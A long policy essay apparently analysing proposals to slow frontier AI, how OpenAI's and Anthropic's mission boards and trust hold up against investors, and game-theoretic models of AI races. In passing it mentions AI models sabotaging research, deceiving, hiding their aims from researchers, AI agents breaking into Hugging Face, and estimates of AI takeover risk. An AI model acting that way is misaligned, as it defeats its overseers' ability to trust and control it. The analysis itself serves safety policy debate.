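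Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December that labs can't compare these scores because each tests its models on its own code. He also warned that a cap on perplexity would push labs towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, both have a loss of about 0.904, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's own capability index. The difference arose after the stage that perplexity measures, so a perplexity cap would apply equally to both models. A shared limit would need a common test that covers the finished model, and someone other than the lab to run it.

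### A cap on risk

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, written in the week after the open letter, offers the US government four options. The simplest is a temporary pause in which labs must use all their computing power to serve customers. A milder version would reserve 70% for customers and 25% for safety research, leaving 5% for making models more capable. Labs would have to publish the safety research, so a lab that secretly used the safety share to improve its models would pay for all the work and give its rivals the results.

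Another option is a longer form of Amodei's waiting period, in which labs could use a model for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier.

The group would prefer to limit risk directly, if the government could do so well. Outside assessors with employee-level access would study each company's safety case and estimate the chance that its work over a coming period would lead to an irreversible AI takeover. The government would average the estimates and forbid the company to exceed a cap, for example 1% a month. A company could advance as fast as it liked while its estimated risk stayed below the cap.

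A cap of 1% a month is very high. If three companies each ran that risk for 17 months, and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one takeover would be

1 − 0.99⁵¹ ≈ 40%.

That is about the total risk in the group's example, compared with 75% at full speed. The group chose the figure because the US might achieve it alone while staying ahead of China, and it acknowledges that aviation regulators allow only a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

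Unlike a limit on computing power, a risk cap rewards a lab for using safer methods. A lab that caught its model sabotaging research would have a reason to withdraw the model instead of just training the next one more slowly. Labs could also agree to use a safer algorithm that was ten times less efficient, because it would lower each lab's assessed risk.

But nobody knows how to measure such a risk to the nearest percentage point. The AI Futures Project admits that existing outside reports give no such numbers and that companies would press assessors for low ones. It also warns that a government could use these judgements to punish a company it disliked. That worry is hard to dismiss, because a judge found that one of the Pentagon's actions against Anthropic was unlawful retaliation. A fixed share of computing power is cruder, but everyone can see whether the government applies it equally.

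### An international halt

The AI Futures Project would prefer an international agreement. Its July proposal, *AI 2040: Plan A*, calls for a verified US–China slowdown that would delay superintelligence until 2040, as Axios reported.

MIRI wants development halted. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that building superintelligence with anything like current techniques and understanding would lead to human extinction. If they are right, a 1% monthly cap makes no sense, because no lab could honestly meet it near the threshold of superintelligence.

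The institute's proposed treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would create a coalition led by the US and China. Its members would limit the size of training runs, track AI chips to check compliance, and ban research that leads towards superintelligence. The research ban matters because a more efficient learning method could produce a dangerous model with less computing power than the treaty allows. People could keep using existing AI. The authors believe the agreement would be technically sufficient if countries adopted it now, though advances in AI could weaken it. They accept that the political will doesn't yet exist.

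| Proposal | What it limits | Who enforces it | What ends the restriction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open letter | Nothing yet; it asks for the tools | Nobody yet | Not specified |
| Amodei's waiting period | Using a much stronger model to build the next | US government | 60 to 90 days pass |
| Amodei's thresholds | Training and deploying more capable models | US government, with licensed testers | Matching gains in safety and security |
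| OpenAI's thresholds | Capability relative to people | Not specified | Proof of sufficient safeguards at each step |
| AI Futures Project's risk cap | Each company's estimated risk | US government, with outside assessors | No end date; labs may advance while under the cap |
| MIRI's halt | Large training runs and research towards superintelligence | A coalition of governments | Development can proceed without catastrophic risk |

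### What labs would do with the time

When campaigners called for a pause in 2023, Amodei thought it made little sense because he couldn't see what researchers would do with the extra time. Models couldn't yet act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. Studying their alignment, he writes, would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models misbehave in ways researchers can examine, and he believes an extra year or two of such work could greatly reduce the risk. He considers the matter urgent because AI has sped up its own development since the summer and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

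Supporters of a halt reply that extra time is not enough without a plan, and Hubinger has admitted that Anthropic doesn't yet have one for superintelligence. Barnett and Scher think the problem may take decades to solve, in which case two more years would only postpone the disaster. Results from today's models may also be misleading, because a method that works on a model too weak to hide its aims could fail on a stronger one.

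Amodei explains well why extra time is more valuable now than it was in 2023, but he hasn't shown that a year or two is enough. His thresholds handle that uncertainty better than his waiting period does. If alignment turned out to be very hard, the thresholds would still hold labs back after the waiting period had ended with the problem unsolved.

A halt would also need a research programme, or it would only be a longer delay. The AI Futures Project sees another drawback to stopping too early, because stronger models could help with safety research. It would rather gain most of the extra time late, when progress is fastest and the models are most useful. Its members disagree about whether to slow down aggressively today, but they all want to start with a moderate trial.

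### Who gains from the rules

David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, calls Amodei's legislative plan regulatory capture, meaning the rules would serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. In November he criticised a proposal to apply safety rules to models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), leading models use about 100 times as much. The rules would therefore cover a developer with 1% of a leading lab's computing power, and that developer could less easily afford the paperwork.

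Lehane answers that the requirements should cover only the handful of rich labs at the frontier and exempt startups. That is a good reply if the law sets the threshold near the frontier and raises it as the frontier moves, which a fixed limit of 10²⁵ wouldn't do. Sacks's charge also fits audits better than capability thresholds, because audits cost a small company proportionately more, while a capability threshold stops the leader first and gives its rivals time to catch up.

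Sacks has also argued that labs don't need Washington's permission to slow down (Bolt, 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*). The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic show that he is right about short delays. But neither company can make the other stop, and competitors that privately agree to hold back their products risk breaking antitrust law.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) makes a different objection. He believes Amodei is sincere but thinks the company winning the race shouldn't write its rules. He notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares while its chief executive called for restraint, and that it wants governments to require tests it already carries out. Bank supervisors, whom Amodei cites as a model for embedded evaluators, have power only because the government requires banks to admit them.

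Amodei's November principles partly answer Karpf's objection, because they would make evaluators compulsory and let testers block a training run. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also quotes Amodei insisting that states should remain free to pass stricter laws and that obeying the rules shouldn't protect a company from lawsuits. A company trying only to protect itself would be unlikely to ask for either. But Anthropic can't answer the objection alone. Legislators would have to set the thresholds themselves and consider rules that no lab has proposed.

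### China and the cost of delay

A limit on American labs doesn't bind Chinese ones. Amodei rejects a halt partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build AI first, and he wants tighter export controls alongside any slowdown. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead at about four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the US stopped, because Chinese labs learn so much from American models and algorithms. If American labs race ahead with poor security, they might only give China better models to steal.

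If China got too close, the US could lift its limit and speed up again, but it would be doing so when the race was tightest and the models were probably most dangerous. A domestic limit can therefore delay development by about a year at most. An international agreement could delay it by decades, but would need China's consent. If the agreement collapsed, labs could suddenly use large amounts of spare computing power for training, and progress might be faster than before.

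Delay also means more deaths if AI would have cured diseases sooner. Amodei's father died of an illness that became curable a few years later, and Amodei survived a cancer that doctors couldn't have treated fifty years ago. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project told Semafor that people can enjoy AI's benefits only if they avoid its risks. He thinks the economy might double every year even under Plan A, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

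How much delay is worthwhile depends on the size of the risk. If a catastrophe would deprive humanity of a century of benefits, a one-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than one percentage point. A 20-year halt would have to lower it by more than 20 points. That is possible if the risk is 75%, but if the risk is 5%, no delay longer than five years is worthwhile, even one that removes the risk entirely. The calculation also leaves out the harm of waiting to people who are ill now, who might not live to see the benefits.

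Sacks thinks the fear has been exaggerated and told CBS News in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026) that it was "becoming a panic". In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues find evidence of rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but they are less sure how much this would speed up AI as a whole. The AI Futures Project's nine-month rule might appeal to people with such doubts, because keeping the newest models out of research would slow labs sharply only if AI adds a lot to the speed of that research.

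## Whether mission boards and trusts hold against investors

Congress has not limited the pace of AI development, so companies still decide whether to hold back a model. The argument for mission-bound companies depends on a legal structure being able to keep them careful when that costs money. Investors normally influence a company by electing its directors, voting on changes to its charter or suing. A mission structure gives some of these powers to other people. But investors can also refuse to invest more, and employees can leave. OpenAI's board faced both pressures in November 2023.

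### Five days at OpenAI

At the time, OpenAI's nonprofit board controlled the whole organisation, and investors in the for-profit subsidiary had no vote on the board's membership. Three of the six directors worked at OpenAI: chief executive Sam Altman, board chair Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The three outside directors were technology executive Adam D'Angelo, policy researcher Helen Toner and entrepreneur Tasha McCauley.

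On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They named Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as interim chief executive and removed Brockman as chair. Brockman resigned that evening.

On Saturday, Microsoft and other investors pressed the board to take Altman back. Talks failed on Sunday, and the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. Late that night Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that he would hire Altman and Brockman. On Monday more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to follow them to Microsoft unless the board resigned. Sutskever signed their letter and said publicly that he regretted his part in the dismissal.

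Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley lost their board seats, while D'Angelo kept his.

People still disagree about why the board acted. Stokel-Walker (2026) notes in *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* that an independent review blamed a breakdown in trust, not concerns about AI safety. Toner later said that Altman had withheld information for years and given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Sutskever testified that he had sent the outside directors a long memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying. These accounts can be reconciled, because directors who can't believe what the chief executive tells them about safety have a safety problem even if no particular model worries them.

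The board had the legal power to dismiss Altman, and nobody outvoted it or took it to court. It lost because the staff could leave and Microsoft could employ them. Many employees also had money at stake, since they were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. But the directors gave the staff almost no explanation, so the episode is weak evidence of what would happen to a board that could cite a dangerous model as its reason.

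### OpenAI after the 2025 recapitalisation

OpenAI's recapitalisation in October 2025 replaced its investors' capped returns with ordinary shares in the new public benefit corporation. An earlier plan would have left the nonprofit mainly giving out grants. Ellen Aprill, a nonprofit law expert whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, thinks the final settlement protects the mission better than that plan would have.

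The OpenAI Foundation owns too little stock to win an ordinary shareholder vote, so its control depends on its right to appoint and remove the company's directors. OpenAI confirmed that right in a memorandum of understanding with California's attorney general.

The memorandum also gives the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee the legal power to require changes to safety procedures and to halt a model's release, even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. Delaware's attorney general obtained a further commitment that the company's directors will consider only the mission on safety and security questions. This is stricter than the usual duty of a public benefit corporation's directors.

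Most of the people who would enforce it are also bound by it. Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board, so they would usually be reviewing their own decisions. Aprill says of their position that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

The two exceptions are Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined in September 2026. Christiano can attend the company's board meetings but can't vote there. Two of 11 directors can raise an alarm, but they can't replace the company's board by themselves.

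There is no publicly known case of the committee halting a release or overruling management. Aprill points out that companies like OpenAI don't have to publish much about how they govern themselves, so the committee may have intervened privately.

If the Foundation neglected its mission, the attorneys general could sue it. Anyone else who sued would be much less likely to succeed. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and donated tens of millions of dollars to it, sued, claiming that its leaders had betrayed its charitable purpose. In May 2026 a federal jury in California found that he had sued too late, and the judge accepted the verdict. The restructuring therefore stood without a ruling on whether OpenAI had broken its promises.

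### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic designed its Long-Term Benefit Trust when it still had little at stake. The company explains in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that it wanted directors to have the incentives to balance profit and public benefit at "key junctures" with consequences far beyond Anthropic. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), the trust would at first choose one of five directors, then two and eventually three. It can now choose four of seven.

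Anthropic's trust has five seats for trustees, who have no financial interest in the company. They serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. An ordinary trust has beneficiaries who can sue its trustees, but Anthropic's is a "purpose trust", whose trustees pursue an aim rather than serve beneficiaries.

Neil Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, chairs the trust. The other trustees in October 2026 were Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, Richard Fontaine, who heads the think tank CNAS, and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. Mowshowitz thinks they look like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

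Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, calls the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He told Stokel-Walker that the founders' role in choosing the first trustees could either help preserve the mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence.

Anthropic's trustees can advise the company and choose directors. Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) points out that the company's share-sale filing explicitly denies them any authority over daily management or strategy. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) overstates the trust's direct power when it describes the trust as an opaque body that can stop company decisions.

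Anthropic has to warn its trustees about some decisions in advance. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a LessWrong post about the company's charter before the listing, gives the example of transferring a sufficiently capable model. The trustees could then ask their directors to block the transfer.

Mission boards and trusts haven't always used the power they have. One of the trust's four directors, Jay Kreps, resigned in May 2026, and his seat was still empty in late October. During those months the trust's directors held three of six seats instead of four of seven, so the trust had lost its majority. Under the charter that loops describes, the chief executive could normally break a tie.

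### The founders' half of the vote

Since the November 2026 listing, the founders have also been able to elect the three directors the trust doesn't choose, because they hold 50.1% of general shareholder votes. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the extra votes were meant to help insulate the founders from outside shareholders.

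Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, puts each founder's holding at about 240 million ordinary shares and reports that the company put 846.8 million shares, about 5% of its stock, into a charitable fund. On those figures, the seven founders together own roughly a tenth of the company. They could give away nearly all of their shares and still control the vote.

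The founders' special share disappears if, for 90 days, fewer than three of them remain in the company that holds it. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the board would then divide into three groups of directors serving three-year terms. An investor who bought most of the voting stock would need several years to replace even the directors whom ordinary shareholders elect.

Employees have some power too. 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch article, explains that one of the trust's four board seats is for a "designated" director. If the trust nominates someone for this seat, or removes its holder without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse and put the matter to an employee vote. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and co-founder, sits on that committee. The trust can therefore choose only three of the seven directors without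 the company's agreement, the same number as the founders choose.

It is also unclear how easily shareholders could remove the trust. The charter that loops describes allowed them to convert the trust's special share into ordinary stock only with the trust's consent and large majorities of several classes of shareholders. loops therefore infers that any way to dissolve the trust without its consent must be in the trust agreement. Neither that agreement nor a voting agreement that might restrict which directors the trust can appoint was public in early October. Before the listing, AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that stockholders could apparently overrule or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic hadn't shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked.

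The listing may have made it less likely that investors will abolish the trust. If abolishing it takes, say, 75% of all shareholder votes, outside investors can't do it without the founders, who now hold 50.1%. But if the agreement counts only ordinary shares, the founders' special share doesn't protect the trust. Readers can't tell from the charter which votes count without seeing the terms of the trust agreement.

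### If investors want a release and the trust's directors don't

Suppose Anthropic has filled all seven board seats and finished a new model. Investors want the company to sell it this quarter, but the four directors the trust chose want to wait.

Amazon and Google have no vote, and the founders can outvote the public shareholders. Companies also don't normally ask shareholders to approve a product release. The trust's directors win the board vote four to three and order management to wait.

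The directors can block a model's release only if the decision reaches them in time. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he hadn't seen an explicit requirement for such decisions to go to the board. If management released the model without asking, the directors could dismiss the chief executive and withdraw the model, but they couldn't undo anything users had already done with it.

If the founders side with the investors, the two groups still can't remove the trust's directors, so they have to persuade one of the four to change sides. If the designated director does, the board votes four to three for release. The trust could try to replace that director, but the nominating committee could object and call an employee vote. The staff would then effectively decide whether to release the model. They would understand its dangers better than most shareholders, but many of them own stock that would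 gain from a successful release. Mowshowitz has this situation in mind when he writes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

Investors might gain more influence if the founders disagreed. If a majority of the founders could not agree on how to vote, the votes of their special share would split in the same way as those of ordinary shareholders. Public investors would then, in effect, choose the founders' three directors, but they would still be one seat short of a majority.

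The investors could also sue. Under Delaware law, shareholders in a listed public benefit corporation can enforce the directors' duty to balance interests if together they own 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At the $1.5 trillion valuation in KSL's article, $2 million is about 0.00013% of Anthropic. So almost any large investor could bring a case, but people the model might harm couldn't unless they owned enough stock.

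The investors would probably lose, because a court will accept almost any balance that a reasonable person could defend if the directors are well informed and have no conflict of interest. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), the law professor Stavros Gadinis contrasts this with the sale of Twitter, whose directors had to accept Musk's very high offer even if they thought he was the wrong owner. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have taken that worry into account. The same freedom would protect Anthropic's directors if they chose to release a risky model, because they could argue that the benefits outweighed the danger.

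Investors would have more leverage through money than through a lawsuit. Anthropic has enough cash to survive a delay of a few months, but its commitments to buy computing power would make a long one very expensive. Legally, the trust's directors can resist outside investors. They would have much more trouble resisting the founders and most of the staff at once, as OpenAI's board discovered.

In the same dispute at OpenAI, Kolter's committee could halt the release even if every director of the company wanted it to go ahead. Anthropic's trustees have no power that direct. But the committee belongs to a Foundation whose board has mostly the same members as the company's, whereas none of Anthropic's trustees sits on Anthropic's board.

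### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind has no mission board that could overrule its owner, Alphabet. DeepMind's founders spent years asking Google for more legal independence, but the talks ended without success in 2021. Alphabet's co-founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, have long held just over half of its votes through special shares. If DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, wanted to delay a model and Alphabet's management refused, he could argue or resign, but he would have no legal right to overrule them. Google included its old motto, "Don't Be Evil", in its 2004 share prospectus, but the motto wasn't legally binding, as ABC News points out.

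Investors can't force a release at Meta or SpaceX either, because Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk can outvote them. A founder with that much power can give up profit for safety as easily as any trust can. He can also change his mind, and no other shareholder or director can overrule him for long. Musk's xAI began as a Nevada benefit corporation but had dropped that status by May 2024, well before it became part of SpaceX.

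| Company | Who chooses the directors | Who controls other shareholder votes | Legal duty to a public mission | Known use of mission powers against management |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | The Foundation chooses all of them | No single shareholder | Yes, with extra commitments to two states | The old nonprofit board dismissed Altman in 2023 |
| Anthropic | The trust chooses four, with a possible employee vote on one; the founders choose three | The founders | Yes | None |
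| Alphabet | Shareholders, mainly Page and Brin | Page and Brin | No | No such powers |
| Meta | Zuckerberg | Zuckerberg | No | No such powers |
| SpaceX, owner of xAI | Musk | Musk | No | No such powers |

Founder control is enough to protect a lab from its investors. Mission boards and trusts matter more as a check on the founders. Anthropic combines founder control with a trust, so it is well protected from investors, but its protection from its founders depends on the trustees and perhaps on the staff.

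### Too weak or too powerful?

In a November 2026 study for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, Lévesque found that Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic all put money ahead of mission. She compared the companies with one another and over time, because OpenAI has been a nonprofit, a company with capped returns and a public benefit corporation. She described their structures, assessed their corporate practices, and then considered ways to enforce their missions.

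All three companies claim to work for humanity's benefit, and Lévesque thinks they all start from the view that AI matters too much to leave to ordinary corporate incentives. She argues that they still end up "resolving any tensions in favor of financial interest" because AI is expensive. A company that must keep raising money to train and run its models has to satisfy its investors, regardless of its charter.

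A comparison of three companies in the same expensive race can't show whether their structures are weak or whether competition is too strong for any structure. The phrase "any tensions" is also too strong, because Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms and OpenAI interrupted its own training, and each decision hurt the company that made it. But the companies' leaders made those decisions, and there is no public evidence that a trust or foundation forced them to. These exceptions are better evidence of what the leaders wanted than of what the structures can do, so they don't resolve Lévesque's doubts about the structures.

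In *OpenAI and Anthropic Put Prophets Before Profits*, the law professor Fried (2026) worries that the directors who are supposed to protect the mission have too much power and answer to nobody. They may own little or no stock, investors can't remove them, and their mission allows or even requires them to sacrifice profit. He considers this a risk to investors, especially at OpenAI, and doubts that it will help humanity.

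Fried cites the precedent of Ben & Jerry's, which Unilever bought in 2000 after agreeing to share control with independent directors. The directors chose their own successors and could defend the ice-cream maker's social mission whatever it cost Unilever. Fried calls the experiment a spectacular failure. But the directors couldn't stop Unilever from selling the Ben & Jerry's business in Israel in 2022, though they objected and sued. OpenAI's Foundation has a stronger legal position, because it can replace the company's whole board.

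Fried's point about accountability matters even to people who don't care about investors' profits. If a director blocks a release, the lost sales are easy to count, but nobody can measure the catastrophe the decision may have prevented. That makes it hard to tell a wise director from a timid one. The directors of OpenAI's Foundation and the trustees of Anthropic's trust choose their own successors, and the public has no vote. The attorneys general can act if OpenAI's Foundation breaks the law or its agreements, but not simply because its directors use poor judgement.

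Fried's fear that such directors will sacrifice investors' money has less support. OpenAI's old board is the only one of these bodies known to have used its power against a lab's chief executive, and most of the directors who voted to dismiss him lost their seats within a week.

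## How hard competition pushes labs to go faster

Lévesque's comparison of Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic can't settle whether the companies' structures are weak or competition is too strong for any structure. Several researchers have studied the question using mathematical models of an AI race. These models show under which assumptions labs would race and under which they would slow down, though they can't predict what a particular lab will do.

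### The first to finish wins

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, whatever precautions the losers took.

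A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins. If e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows any capabilities, including its own, and that all of them choose the same s. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth se more to it than letting a rival win. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in those cases it has added ε to the risk of disaster. It stops cutting when the gain equals the loss:

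se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en).

This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team can do better by changing its choice alone. If μ is at least as large as e × n, every team chooses total safety. When μ and e are both 1, two competing teams each choose s = 0.5, which makes the risk of disaster 50%, while five teams each choose s = 0.2, which raises it to 80%. With more rivals, each team is less likely to win, so it has less to lose by choosing less safety.

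Less enmity makes the race safer, but more information makes it more dangerous. With μ still at 1, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these risks of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
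| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take more risk. When all the teams' capabilities are public, the danger comes from close races. Suppose the leader is ahead by Δ and its AI has a probability s of avoiding disaster. The runner-up can win by cutting its own safety to s − Δ, which makes winning worth s − Δ to it. It can also let the leader win, which is worth s(1 − e), where e is the enmity between the teams. It stops competing when these two values are equal, at s = Δ/e. At full enmity (e = 1), a leader that is 0.3 ahead therefore builds an AI with a 70% risk of disaster, and a leader that is barely ahead takes almost no precautions.

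Adding teams can make the race safer when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters much more than risk-taking, because the winner is then less likely to be a weak team that took risks.

The model shows why a lab might cut corners even though it fears a disaster. But in the model, each team chooses only once, so none can slow down after seeing a rival do so, and the winner takes everything. If rivals copy innovations within months, as Zuckerberg says they do, a lab loses less by coming second than the model assumes.

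### The value of a month

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Gan (2026) quantifies the pressure to go faster. His model covers the period from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses a fixed share of its computing power for capability research, devotes 5% to safety research, and uses the rest to serve customers.

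Labs create danger both by running a powerful model and by training a stronger one. Accumulated safety research reduces both dangers. Delaying the next model exposes people to the current one for longer, but researchers also know more about safety when the next one arrives. The second effect is larger in Gan's baseline. If safety research produced no knowledge, delay would only add danger, and labs would have no reason to slow down, even if they all did so together.

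Gan adds up the danger over the whole period as a cumulative hazard, H. The probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), where e is now the mathematical constant 2.718. The value of a month, V, is the amount by which one more month of delay lowers H:

V = H′(x)/τ(x).

Here x is the share of computing power that goes to research. Per unit of x, slightly more research adds H′(x) to the hazard and saves τ(x) months. If V is 8.3% a month, another month lowers H by 0.083. If every lab waits that month, a 75% risk of catastrophe falls to about 73%.

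Labs slow down until V falls to what they lose from a month of delay. Gan calls this loss a hurdle, and its size depends on how the labs make their decisions.

Under a common rule, all the labs wait together. The rule doesn't change who is likely to win, so the only cost is that the labs receive their profits a month later. The monthly discount rate, r, measures that cost, and the hurdle is

V = r.

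Now suppose that N labs decide separately, but that speed doesn't affect who wins the market. A lab that waits by itself removes only its own part of the danger, V/N, and still pays the full cost r. It stops slowing down when V/N = r, so the hurdle rises to

V = Nr.

In a real race, a lab that waits also loses ground. Gan assumes that each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by e^κ, so a larger κ means that speed matters more. If N labs are level, one that waits a month loses a fraction κ(N−1)/N of its chance of winning. The prize for winning makes up a share π of what the lab expects to be worth, and the lab keeps the rest if it survives without winning. Its loss is therefore κ(N−1)π/N, and it stops slowing down when

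V/N = r + κ(N−1)π/N, so V = Nr + κ(N−1)π.

Gan uses three labs, a discount rate of 0.25% a month, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5. The racing hurdle is then

V = 3 × 0.25% + 7.5% × 2 × 0.5 = 0.75% + 7.5% ≈ 8.3% a month.

This is 33 times the hurdle under a common rule. For example, if a month of delay would lower cumulative hazard by 0.05, the three labs would agree to delay together, but none would delay alone.

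| Case | Computing power for research | Length of the period | Risk of catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs, speed doesn't affect who wins | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule that may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two racing labs | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Four racing labs | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

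The hurdle is 5.0% a month for two labs and 10.6% for four. An extra lab gives each of the others one more rival to take the prize from, and each lab takes into account a smaller part of the total danger. The second effect depends on Gan's assumption that each lab causes a smaller part of the danger when there are more labs. If each lab instead stays equally dangerous as others join, labs may slow down, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

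Better safety research also reduces risk by less than it would if labs kept to the same speed, because they respond by going faster. If the research were 25% more productive, the risk would fall from 75% to 63% at the original speed, but only to 66% after labs sped up.

### What Gan's numbers rest on

The 18 months, the 75% risk and the three companies come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, which described itself as highly uncertain and gave the figures "for the sake of example". Gan also assumed that racing labs put half their computing power into research, and then chose κ to produce that result. The 8.3% figure is therefore the value of a month at a speed he imposed, not a measurement of how hard labs compete.

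The calculation implies that if AI is this dangerous and labs race this fast, impatience and indifference to shared harm can't explain their speed, because together they account for a hurdle of only 0.75%. The other 7.5 percentage points must come from something else, which in Gan's model is the prize.

Labs race because they want the prize and because each counts only a third of the danger, and each reason strengthens the other. The share of the danger attributed to the prize therefore depends on which reason is removed first. If speed stopped affecting who wins, that alone would close 91% of the gap in risk between racing and a common rule. If each lab first had to count all the danger it causes, then removing the prize would close only 39% of the gap. When Gan starts from a 25% risk instead of 75%, these figures fall to 69% and 20%.

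Under some assumptions, no value of κ makes labs put 50% of their computing power into research. This happens if the full-speed period is shorter than about 13 months, because the same danger then falls in fewer months, so each extra month of exposure is worse and delay is worth less. It also happens if a 12-month pause would leave the risk above about 49%, or if more than about 79% of the danger comes from having models in use rather than from training stronger ones. Labs can still push hard in these cases. If κ stays at 0.075 and the full-speed period is 9 or 12 months, they put 95% of their computing power into research.

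The fit fails for a different reason if the full-speed risk is below about 11.8%. At a risk of 10%, a month of delay at the assumed speed is worth only 0.63%, which is less than the 0.75% hurdle without a prize. Labs would then go faster than Gan assumed even if speed didn't help them win. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median risk estimates were 5% to 10%, though the surveys didn't ask about a full-speed race. If the risk is that low, labs don't need fierce competition to go fast, because waiting gains them little. At a 10% risk, a common rule would still slow them down, because 0.63% is above its hurdle of 0.25%.

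The benchmark is also a common rule that suits the labs, because it includes their own losses from a catastrophe but not everyone else's. A rule that served the public could therefore be stricter. On the other hand, Gan leaves out the revenue labs earn from sales along the way. This makes cutting research to 0.06% look too easy, since real labs need new models to keep their customers.

### When labs can respond to each other

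Labs in Gan's model choose a speed once, but in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can change speed at any time and react to each other. Safety knowledge advances at a constant speed g, slower than the firms' top speed of 1. Whenever the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety knowledge, there is some risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits. A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at rate β as its rival improves.

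If both firms slow down, each gives up some growth, but neither suffers from the other's progress, so the cost depends on α − β. A firm that slows down alone pays the full α. Let λ be the danger of racing, expressed as a constant rate of disaster. The outcome depends on how λ compares with two cutoffs:

- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race, and lasting restraint isn't an equilibrium.
- If λ is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both racing and pacing are equilibria.
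- If λ is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium but racing at all times isn't.

In one of their examples, α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, which puts the cutoffs at 0.5 and 1, and λ is 0.9. If the firms start level, each would earn about 16% more if both paced than if both raced. But a leader that slows down until its rival catches up, while the rival keeps racing, earns about 1.5% less than if it had raced, so neither firm can get the gain from pacing by slowing down alone.

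This result is more hopeful than Gan's, because two selfish firms can hold back without a government if each expects the other to do the same. But they have to agree, at least roughly, on how large λ is. Hubinger and Sacks, for instance, disagree strongly about how dangerous AI is. A lab led by someone who shared Sacks's view might keep racing even if everyone else was ready to slow down.

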